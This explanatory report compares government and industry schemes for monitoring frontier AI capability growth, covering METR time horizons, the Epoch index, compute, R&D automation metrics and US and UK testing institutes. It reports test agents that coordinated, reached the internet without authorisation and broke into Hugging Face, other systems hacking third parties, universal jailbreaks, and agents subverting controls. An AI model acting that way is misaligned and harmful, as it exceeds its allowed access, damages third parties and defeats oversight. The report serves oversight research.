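# Monitoring the growth of AI capabilities: government projects and industry agreements compared

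## Why capability growth might be monitored, and by whom

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the highest capability of its day. Only a few companies train such models. These frontier developers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Since at least 2021, researchers have proposed that someone outside any single company should track how fast these models improve. The proposals differ on who that should be and, now more sharply, on how much of a company's internal work the tracker should be able to see.

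Capability growth is the rate at which the best models become able to do harder or longer tasks. A common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that in March 2024 the company's Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of twelve hours. The last increase is eightfold, or three doublings in twelve months, which fits the essay's estimate of one doubling roughly every four months, compared with one every seven months in the earlier trend.

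The pace of capability growth can change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports another example, in which the best score on the research group's index of model capability grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. Detecting that change required a long series of measurements on one scale rather than a single test.

### Where the evidence sits

Anyone with an account can test a released model. The trouble is that companies put their newest models to work in-house first, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out, and much can happen before an outsider sees anything. Leaving those models out can change the answer. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that public models alone support a story of one jump and an otherwise steady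 pace, and that the story collapses once the internal models go on the chart. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build their own successors.) When METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, found in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, its evidence included several unreleased models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

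Other evidence concerns how a company does its research and can't be found by testing models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists the number of experiments a company runs, the pattern of failures, and the share of code and experiment design produced by AI agents (models that carry out multi-step work on their own). All of this is proprietary, and the paper concludes that the developers are best placed to track it. They also have the most at stake in the result. *The Closing Window* (2026) raises a more basic concern for governments, warning that a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

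Events in the summer of 2026 made this less hypothetical. In July, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had assigned to separate cybersecurity tests coordinated with one another, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. One of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI said it had never intended to release. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta systems also hacked third parties during testing.

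### What monitoring is, and what it is not

This report uses the definitions in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021). Measurement is gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring is measuring repeatedly over time to detect changes. The paper's example is facial recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project tested commercial systems from IBM, Microsoft and others and found that their performance varied by gender and skin type. A year later the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred such systems and found large demographic disparities. Each study covered one point in time, but a government that kept running the tests would know whether the disparities were shrinking, and at which companies.

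Verification is the separate task of checking that what a party reports is true and complete. A developer could publish monthly scores for years while leaving out its best model, and readers would not know. Anthropic's essay discusses a possible pause in development and treats detection as a lower standard than verification. It describes even detection as much harder for AI than for other technologies, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

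Governments already test models one at a time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, had run more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, and had agreements with five developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. A presidential order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to volunteer access to certain models up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, as R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) explains. Tests like these can show whether a particular model is dangerous, but they reveal much less about how fast capabilities are growing. They are also timed around planned releases, so a prototype like the one in the Hugging Face breach might never be tested. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) similarly criticises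 the reports that developers publish with their models, which cover individual models at public release and leave out how a company organises its research, or how much of it the company has handed to internal agents.

Monitoring also differs from regulation, though people have confused the two from the start. VentureBeat covered Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 paper under the headline *An outline for government regulation of AI*, but the paper's main request was for better information. Whittlestone and Clark hoped this information would let governments intervene earlier and less heavily than they would through regulation. The confusion is understandable, because they also listed checking compliance with the law among the uses of their data.

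Slowing development is a further step beyond monitoring it. Chan and colleagues place visibility into automated research under one priority and steering or constraining that research under another. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend transparency measures but are unsure whether the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the drawbacks. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which staff at several developers signed in July 2026, calls for the tools to slow down but does not yet ask anyone to use them. *The Closing Window*, however, recommends that governments track capabilities so that they know when to restrain development. A company that reads this has good reason to ask who will eventually receive its figures before it agrees to report them.

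### The 2021 proposal

Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark, then at Anthropic, began with several unpleasant surprises: the spread of facial recognition through private firms such as Clearview AI, deepfake video, biased vision and language systems, and recommendation systems that radicalised people. In each case, they argued, the underlying technology had been in development for well over a decade, and governments could have monitored its progress. Officials instead convened experts when trouble arose, which was too slow. Whittlestone and Clark compared monitoring AI to collecting inflation figures and traffic counts, which governments do routinely.

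They wanted governments to track the behaviour of systems already in use, including their biases, their robustness in unfamiliar conditions and their potential for misuse. Where no good test existed, they thought governments should pay for one. They also wanted governments to track new capabilities, and thought much of the data for this was already public. Researchers published their scores on shared benchmarks such as ImageNet, for image recognition, and SuperGLUE, for language, and counting papers would show which fields were attracting attention. Governments could also track the inputs to research (computing power, data and money), which might give earlier warning than performance scores. For language models, computing power and capability were linked directly enough that monitoring the heaviest users of computing power could reveal who was about to build a powerful system.

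Governments could then look more closely at fields they cared about, such as medical diagnosis for Britain's National Health Service or software that attacks other software. Comparing one series with another would also be useful. If offensive uses of AI in computer security were developing much faster than defensive ones, a government might fund defensive work.

Whittlestone and Clark argued firmly that governments should own this infrastructure. In-house work would fit policymakers' needs more closely, build a group of public servants who understood the technology, and give a government tools it could apply to new questions without depending on outside suppliers. Contractors and universities could do much of the work, provided the government set the objectives and kept the core datasets and search tools. Whittlestone and Clark also worried that, without active government involvement, industry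 might capture the standards for assessing AI systems and "mark their own work".

They recognized that their proposal could fail if a government set up a measurement body that had no connection to decision-makers and produced figures nobody had asked for. To avoid this, they proposed starting with small pilot projects, each tied to a policy need and a named customer inside government. One would track who controlled the talent, computing power and data behind AI progress, and another would run competitions to find weaknesses in widely used vision systems.

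The paper predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would exploit the lack of monitoring to deploy technology that harmed others. The gap in knowledge between government and industry would widen until some deployment surprised policymakers and led to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". Private interests would also fund their own measurement schemes, which would serve commercial ends.

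The prediction about surprise has held up best. According to Nolan, the Trump administration spent two months of mid-2026 restricting and selectively releasing frontier models under few rules, and two Anthropic models went out of service for several weeks. But these were executive actions, not laws, and both Washington and London had AI testing bodies by then, so the prediction's condition that governments do nothing was only partly met. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that details about the technology and its risks have come primarily from the companies. This is close to the paper's warning about who would fill the gap, although METR, a nonprofit, doesn't fit that warning well. The prediction about harmful deployments is worded too loosely to score.

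The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) took up the idea in Britain. It considered which gaps in existing monitoring the government was well placed to fill and how the government could track the development of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that many products are built on.

### The question of access

A footnote now looks like the most dated passage in the 2021 paper. Under it, governments would study what was commercially available and seek no more information than an ordinary customer could expect. The paper was "not advocating" privileged access to companies' internal intellectual property. It allowed one exception, for confidential exchanges between industry and government about emerging security threats.

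This limit was reasonable in 2021, when the worrying systems were on the market and much of the research was in public papers. It no longer is, because AI research is being automated. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. Better systems may also speed up the development of still better ones. This feedback loop would be under way inside a company well before customers noticed, and Anthropic concedes in its essay that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. To judge whether the loop could accelerate out of control, Chan and colleagues want to know how companies divide research spending among staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI workers, a breakdown that customers cannot see.

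Clark also co-wrote that 2026 paper, which urges policymakers to consider requiring standardised reports to governments and outside auditors, and perhaps placing auditors inside some companies. These measures would give privileged access, and such requests are no longer confined to academic papers. In October 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation that would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

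The companies' case for withholding information has some merit. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the company's heavy redactions to METR's November report by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to move faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Both reasons are much stronger against publication than against disclosure to an assessor bound by confidentiality, and Anthropic had shown METR a range of sensitive data. Access alone may not be enough, however. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to ensure that the results of such access are useful.

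### Who might do it, and what to ask

A single state can do the monitoring. It can compel answers by law and handle classified material, but its reach is roughly limited to its own companies and territory. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a version in which developers notify the government before a frontier training run, report large data centres and share the results of safety tests, and may get access to scarce advanced chips in return. Chan and colleagues caution that poorly designed powers over the pace of research could let a government slow every company except a favourite.

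Several states could pool their findings or set up a joint body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). This would reach further than one state could alone, but rival governments would have to trust the same inspectors. The developers could also agree among themselves to measure and share the same things. They have the data and the staff who understand it, and they don't have to wait for a legislature. But they are also competitors, and any of them can withdraw if the law doesn't require them to take part.

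The remaining option is an independent assessor, which a state can require or the members of a pact can hire. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests embedding audit teams in developers, modeled on compliance monitors in finance. It also lists espionage and protected channels for whistleblowers, neither of which needs the company's consent.

Such different arrangements can be compared by asking what is measured, who sees the results, who checks them, and what follows from them. These questions expose gaps in the "Paris call for AI safety and security", a November 2026 declaration that Canada, France and several other states signed alongside ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The signatories promise to disclose the capabilities, limitations and risks of frontier models, which may or may not include the pace of growth. Global News' *Canada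 joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* describes a planned public repository of risk assessments in a standard format, limited to non-sensitive information. Checking would depend on the companies' promise to permit what BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* calls "some independent testing". The declaration is weakest on what follows from the results. The companies undertake to give early warnings and to shut systems down when things go wrong, but the declaration is non-binding, and neither the US and Chinese governments nor Google and Meta have signed it.

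## What would be measured

An outside monitor could track how well models do on tests, how much computing power is used to develop the models, or how much of a developer's research is done by AI systems. Test scores have the longest public record, and most claims about the pace of AI are based on them.

### Time horizons

A minister can't tell from a score of 70% on a coding test what a model could do at work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed a measure that is easier to interpret, the time horizon. METR, which ran the study, has since extended the series of measurements, and the UK AI Security Institute tracks cyber capabilities in a similar way.

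The calculation has three steps, as foxphilip explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. First, METR times skilled people on a large set of software and research tasks, which range from a few seconds to many hours. The average time of the successful attempts becomes the task's length. Second, a model attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates the length of a task to the model's chance of completing it. Third, METR reads off the length at which that chance falls to 50%. A simple way to write the curve is:

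p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 16 hours and β is 1. The model would complete a 16-hour task half the time, a 4-hour task 80% of the time and a 64-hour task 20% of the time, so its 80% horizon is 4 hours. These numbers are close to METR's results for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026. Because the horizon depends so heavily on the success rate chosen, two horizons are comparable only if they use the same one.

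The doubling time comes from comparing horizons across release dates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes nine months later. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. METR fits a line through many models, not just two. Its January update, Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026), put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Later estimates are mostly around four months.

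The trend is more certain than individual models' time horizons. For example, Anthropic's June essay put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about an hour and a half, while METR put it at 60 minutes. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%.

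If every horizon is twice as long as it should be, the ratio between any two is still correct, and the doubling time depends only on that ratio. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks. If they did, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

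### Running out of hard tasks

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails. By January 2026 its suite had relatively few of these left. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that, as a result, METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, that range covers more than a year of progress. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that METR often had to guess how long the very long ones would take a person. In May METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure values above 16 hours.

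New tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive because someone has to pay skilled people to attempt them. If horizons double every four months, tasks have to become eight times as long each year to keep up. After one year, a 128-hour task, which is more than three working weeks, would have to replace a 16-hour one.

METR attempted this in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, which evaluated public models on skills relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes how METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that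 requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The ability to choose a good research direction is harder to measure than coding skill, and using longer tasks would not fix this. A computer can check whether code runs, so developers can train models on millions of coding problems and METR can score the results automatically. Judging a research direction requires an expert to read each answer, experts disagree, and the value of an idea may take months to become clear. A monitor that used only automatic scoring would get consistent data, but only on the skills that developers find easiest to train.

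Capabilities can also be measured in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher deliver the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent is cheaper. METR tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed in this contest. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. Only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made meaningful improvements, of roughly 1% and 1.5%. The measure includes the cost of computing power for experiments, which the time horizon leaves out, and it gives partial credit. But so far it has been tried on only one contest, and METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

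### Tests and real work

The harshest critic of the time horizon is Witkin, who thinks, in *Against the METR graph*, that it provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. He objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative sample of people and used unrealistic tasks. METR acknowledged that its tasks could all be scored automatically, involved no other agents, rarely required careful use of a limited resource and rarely penalized mistakes. The objection to the sample is fair for individual horizons but weaker for the trend, given ErnestScribbler's results. The objection to the tasks is harder to answer, because no reanalysis of artificial tasks can show how models perform on real ones.

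Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares projections from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google released about AI agents doing the companies' own work. At an 80% success rate, agents could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The benchmark projections were close to nine hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure. Part of the gap may arise because METR's times reflect generally skilled programmers, and a specialist might finish the same task up to ten times faster. Even that would leave a large gap, which Naam attributes to the messiness of real work.

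Naam also argues that OpenAI's real-work horizon is growing much more slowly than the forecasts. Whether it is seems to depend on the success rate chosen. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026 its agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. On the curve above with β set to 1, those gains imply that the horizon doubles every four to five months, close to METR's trend. So the tests may have the direction about right while greatly overstating what agents can do reliably. A monitor would want both test results and success rates on real work, but only the developer has the real-work data.

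### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks wear out. Once the best models score close to 100%, a benchmark can no longer separate them, and any series built on it stops. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by placing many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch's statistical model assigns each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark as:

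score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch adjusts all the values together until the predicted scores fit the real ones as closely as possible. This lets Epoch compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to them.

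According to Epoch AI, the best score on this scale rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 154 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. The best score has recently risen by about 14 or 15 points a year. The table shows the index alongside METR's horizons from January 2026. A correction in March lowered METR's values for recent models by up to 20%.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | ECI score (uncertainty interval) |
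|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 (114.6–132.7) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 141.6 (138.1–143.5) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 150.0 (fixed) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 149.9 (146.6–152.6) |

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 tie on the index, but Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% longer time horizon. The two measures agree better over longer periods. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so 15 points a year would mean a doubling every four months. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the rule comes from the same models that make up METR's series. The index's intervals are about six points wide for recent models, so a year's growth is clear but the difference between two consecutive releases often isn't.

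*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the more basic objection that nobody has a measure of AI capability on which each added unit means the same amount of improvement, as each added degree Celsius means the same amount of extra heat. If so, a move from 130 to 140 on Epoch's scale may be a larger or smaller advance than one from 140 to 150, and a finding that progress has sped up by 90% may partly reflect how Epoch built the scale. The objection applies to time horizons too, since moving from one hour to two may be easier or harder than moving from eight to sixteen.

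Comparing several series offers some protection against being misled by any one of them. Epoch AI found acceleration on three metrics, all focused mainly on programming and mathematics. A fourth, WeirdML V2, did not show the same acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. Epoch cautions that the acceleration may not extend to tasks where correct answers are harder to check.

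Test results are the easiest of the three kinds of data for an outsider to obtain, at least for released models. Testing unreleased models requires the developer's cooperation, which gives the developer room to make choices that change the score. A developer could inflate a result by training towards the benchmark. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, note that companies sometimes do this in ways that carry over poorly to real applications. A developer that wanted its progress to look slow could hand over an older version or limit how much reasoning the model does. Epoch's tables list the reasoning setting beside many of the scores for this reason. An assessor who picks the version and the settings can prevent most of this.

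Publishing a score does very little to help rivals build a better model, but it shows them how far ahead or behind they are, which could encourage a trailing company to hurry.

### Computing power

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. There are two standard ways to estimate it. One is to multiply the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data and by six. The other is to multiply the number of chips, the speed of each chip, the fraction of that speed achieved during the run, and the length of the run. For example, ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of full speed for 90 days, would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. An inspector with both sets of records could compare the two estimates, and a large gap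 would suggest a mistake or a missing run.

Computing power is attractive to monitor mainly because a government could learn something about a developer's total use from its suppliers. Chips need buildings and electricity, and the companies that sell or rent them keep records. Whittlestone and Clark suggested monitoring the heaviest users for this reason in 2021, and lawmakers have since used training compute to decide which models fall under their rules.

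Computing power becomes a less reliable measure of capability as better methods let developers do more with the same amount. Suppose a government sets a threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and training becomes three times as efficient each year. A model that takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train this year would take about 3 × 10^25 two years later, and a monitor that counted only runs above the threshold would miss it. Bengio and colleagues reported in October 2025 that the year's large gains in mathematics and science had come mostly without larger training runs, because developers had found better ways to train models to reason.

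Computing power is still useful for explaining changes in test results. After METR estimated that capability growth at Anthropic had roughly doubled, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could account for much of the change, according to Naam. Their analysis leaves open how much of the gain came from AI. A monitor with only test scores could not compare the gain with the growth in inputs.

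OpenAI has proposed measuring perplexity, which captures some of the gains that raw computing power misses. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of ten means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next tokens, so lower is better. More computing power lowers perplexity, but so do better methods. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports that a METR staff member who posts as Tenobrus considered perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason.

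However, perplexity has a serious limitation, because it covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A government that relied on perplexity would have concluded that OpenAI had made hardly any progress in that time, when it had made a great deal. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Perplexity might be useful as one of several warning signs, especially now that OpenAI's pretraining is improving quickly again, but it would be a poor main measure.

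A developer's total computing power also doesn't show how the developer divides it among large training runs, small experiments, AI agents that do its research, and serving customers. A shift from customers to in-house research would be an early sign that the company expected more from automation. Outsiders can estimate the split from public sources, but precise figures have to come from the developer, and they depend heavily on how it classifies each use. It could record the work of its research agents as ordinary product use, or leave out the computing power that another model used to generate training data. The split is easier to disguise than the total, and it is also more sensitive because it shows rivals which work a company is prioritizing.

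### Automation of AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) has the fullest list of measures for automation, proposing more than a dozen. It divides AI research into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Existing benchmarks mainly cover software engineering, so a model could score well on them while people still did most of the thinking.

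Some of the metrics describe how far automation has gone. They include the number of researchers, how they divide their time, and the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing power, instead of staff. The capital share should rise if agents are replacing researchers, but it would also rise if chips became more expensive, which illustrates why the paper recommends looking at several metrics together.

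Other measures concern oversight, which the paper defines as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. The important quantity is the gap between the oversight the work needs and the oversight it gets, which automation can widen or narrow. Agents leave detailed logs that make their work easier to audit than a person's, but they produce more code and experiments than people can review. To track the gap, a company could record how it uses AI in high-stakes decisions, what its AI systems have permission to do, how often they subvert controls, and how many of their errors human reviewers miss. A rise in both high-stakes use and missed errors would be especially concerning.

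Chan, Padarath and colleagues consider headcount, the distribution of computing power and capital share relatively straightforward for companies to track. They think looking back at which errors reviewers missed takes the most work. They also suggest comparing how much AI is speeding up safety research with how much it is speeding up everything else.

Anthropic put part of this into practice in September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. It reported the share of its research that AI leads, which it calls the R&D Automation Index, along with its oversight of agents and its allocation of computing power. Anthropic counts work as led by Claude when it reaches a level called AL4, at which Claude leads under human supervision. By this measure, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Leading work is a much stricter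 standard than writing code. Anthropic had reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, so most of that code evidently belonged to projects that people still led.

Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to make the ratings. This is practical because there was too much work for people to read, but a Claude model may overrate another Claude model's contribution. A new version of the rater might also rate the same work differently, which would change the index even if nothing in the laboratory had changed. Outside assessors could address both problems by rating a random sample themselves and rerunning the old rater on new data. Until someone does, the rise from under 1% to 26% is good evidence of a large change but only weak evidence of its exact size.

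The other two measurements help to interpret the first. If Claude leads more research, it matters whether people still check its agents as closely as before. The allocation of computing power would show whether the company was committing substantial resources to its agents.

OpenAI instead measures how much its researchers use agents. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, up 62% in a month, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Use on this scale shows that researchers find the agents worth running, but it is weak evidence of how much the agents accomplish. A price cut would also lower the figure even if usage stayed the same. The success rates by type of work are more informative. Agents succeeded on their own 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time when writing code for the systems that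 run finished models.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. But there is good reason to distrust what people report about their own productivity. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced software developers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had actually taken 19% longer. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it tells us almost nothing about how much AI helps today, but it does show that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

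Timing people is no longer an easy substitute. In its February progress report, METR (2026) noted that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on the time each task takes. METR has looked into analysing transcripts of the agents' work instead. Surveys may still be useful for spotting change if a company asks the same questions every quarter, since a constant bias would cancel out, but survey answers are not enough to support a claim that research is moving twice as fast.

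*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes outside knowledge of automation as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases". Automation figures are also the easiest to distort, because the developer decides what counts as a research task and who led it. A company might want to look highly automated to investors but cautious to regulators.

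Developers disagree about how much publication would help their rivals. Anthropic made redactions for fear of helping them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that these covered most of the evidence METR found most informative. OpenAI publishes success rates and spending, and wants the law to require public reporting from every laboratory. The two positions can be reconciled, because the percentage of research led by AI tells rivals little, while an account of which tasks agents do well, and how the company got them to do it, could save a competitor months.

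Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect the sensitive metrics confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Confidential reporting makes sense, but industry totals would be a mistake for this purpose. If one of five equally sized developers doubled its pace and the others stayed the same, the average would rise by only 20%, and governments couldn't tell which company most needed attention.

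## Government testing institutes in the United States and Britain

A government that collected developers' figures in confidence would need an office that could interpret them, and the United States and Britain each have something close to one. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of Britain's technology ministry. Both test frontier models before release, but only with the developers' consent. The British institute reports how fast capabilities are growing. CAISI publishes much less, and it has recently struggled to keep a director.

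### What CAISI receives

CAISI reached its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of developers to five. Meta was not among them. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the new agreements as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first to beat China.

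According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), the May agreements cover evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and research on capabilities and security. Developers may also hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards. This is probably the most useful term for monitoring, because a released model refuses many requests for help with, say, breaking into a network, and a low score can mean either that the model cannot do the task or that it refuses to. If a developer tightened its refusals between two releases, a tester with only the public versions might record a fall in capability when capability had risen.

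Officials can also test models in classified settings, where they can ask about weapons or intelligence work without revealing secrets to the developer's ordinary staff.

All of these terms concern models. As publicly described, the agreements don't give CAISI information about how a developer allocates its computing power or what share of its research is led by AI. CAISI would need that information to explain a jump in its test results.

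CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month since the first agreements. If the centre ran the same tests each time, it has a valuable record of how quickly the leading American models are improving, but the public has seen little of it. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun asking in August why its reports on how safely AI systems perform no longer appeared. Some of its earlier published evaluations were of Chinese models. In September 2025, it reported that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones on performance, cost and security.

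CAISI still publishes some work. In October, it and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The same month, Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI models, published a chemistry benchmark built with CAISI. Guidance and benchmarks are useful, but neither shows what CAISI found when it tested a particular developer's unreleased model.

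### How Britain turns tests into trends

Congress allocates CAISI $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to Associated Press figures. UK AISI has used its money to repeat tests and publish the results as trends. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of testing more than 30 models. In early 2024, models completed roughly one in ten apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, and by 2025 about half. The institute also tested the first model that could do some tasks meant for experts with more than ten years' experience.

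The report tracked safeguards as well as capabilities. AISI's testers looked for universal jailbreaks, methods of getting a model to answer a whole class of forbidden requests. They tested two models released six months apart, and took ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first and more than seven hours in the second. Whittlestone and Clark had hoped governments would make this kind of comparison.

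AISI's time horizon for cyber tasks uses an 80% success rate. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

The revision is large. A horizon that doubles every eight months grows 2.8-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 4.7 months grows nearly sixfold. But the February figure covers only the period since reasoning models appeared in late 2024, so part of the difference may come from the choice of period rather than from anything that happened that winter. A government reading these updates would want each one to include the old estimate recalculated on the new data, because otherwise it might mistake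 a new method for a change in the rate of progress.

AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test whether a model could carry out a whole attack, which separate tasks can't show. The model has to remember what it has found and recover from its mistakes over 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to taking over the network. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reported that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, averaged 1.7 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 9.8.

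Those averages are for attempts limited to ten million tokens each. With a limit of a hundred million, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about 16 steps. A tester who raised the limit between one model and the next would therefore record growth that came only from the extra tokens, so the token limit needs to be published with every score in a trend.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps and became the first model to finish all of them, in three of its ten attempts. GPT-5.5 became the second a few weeks later. The simulated network has no defenders, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms, so these results don't establish that either model could take over a well-defended company's network.

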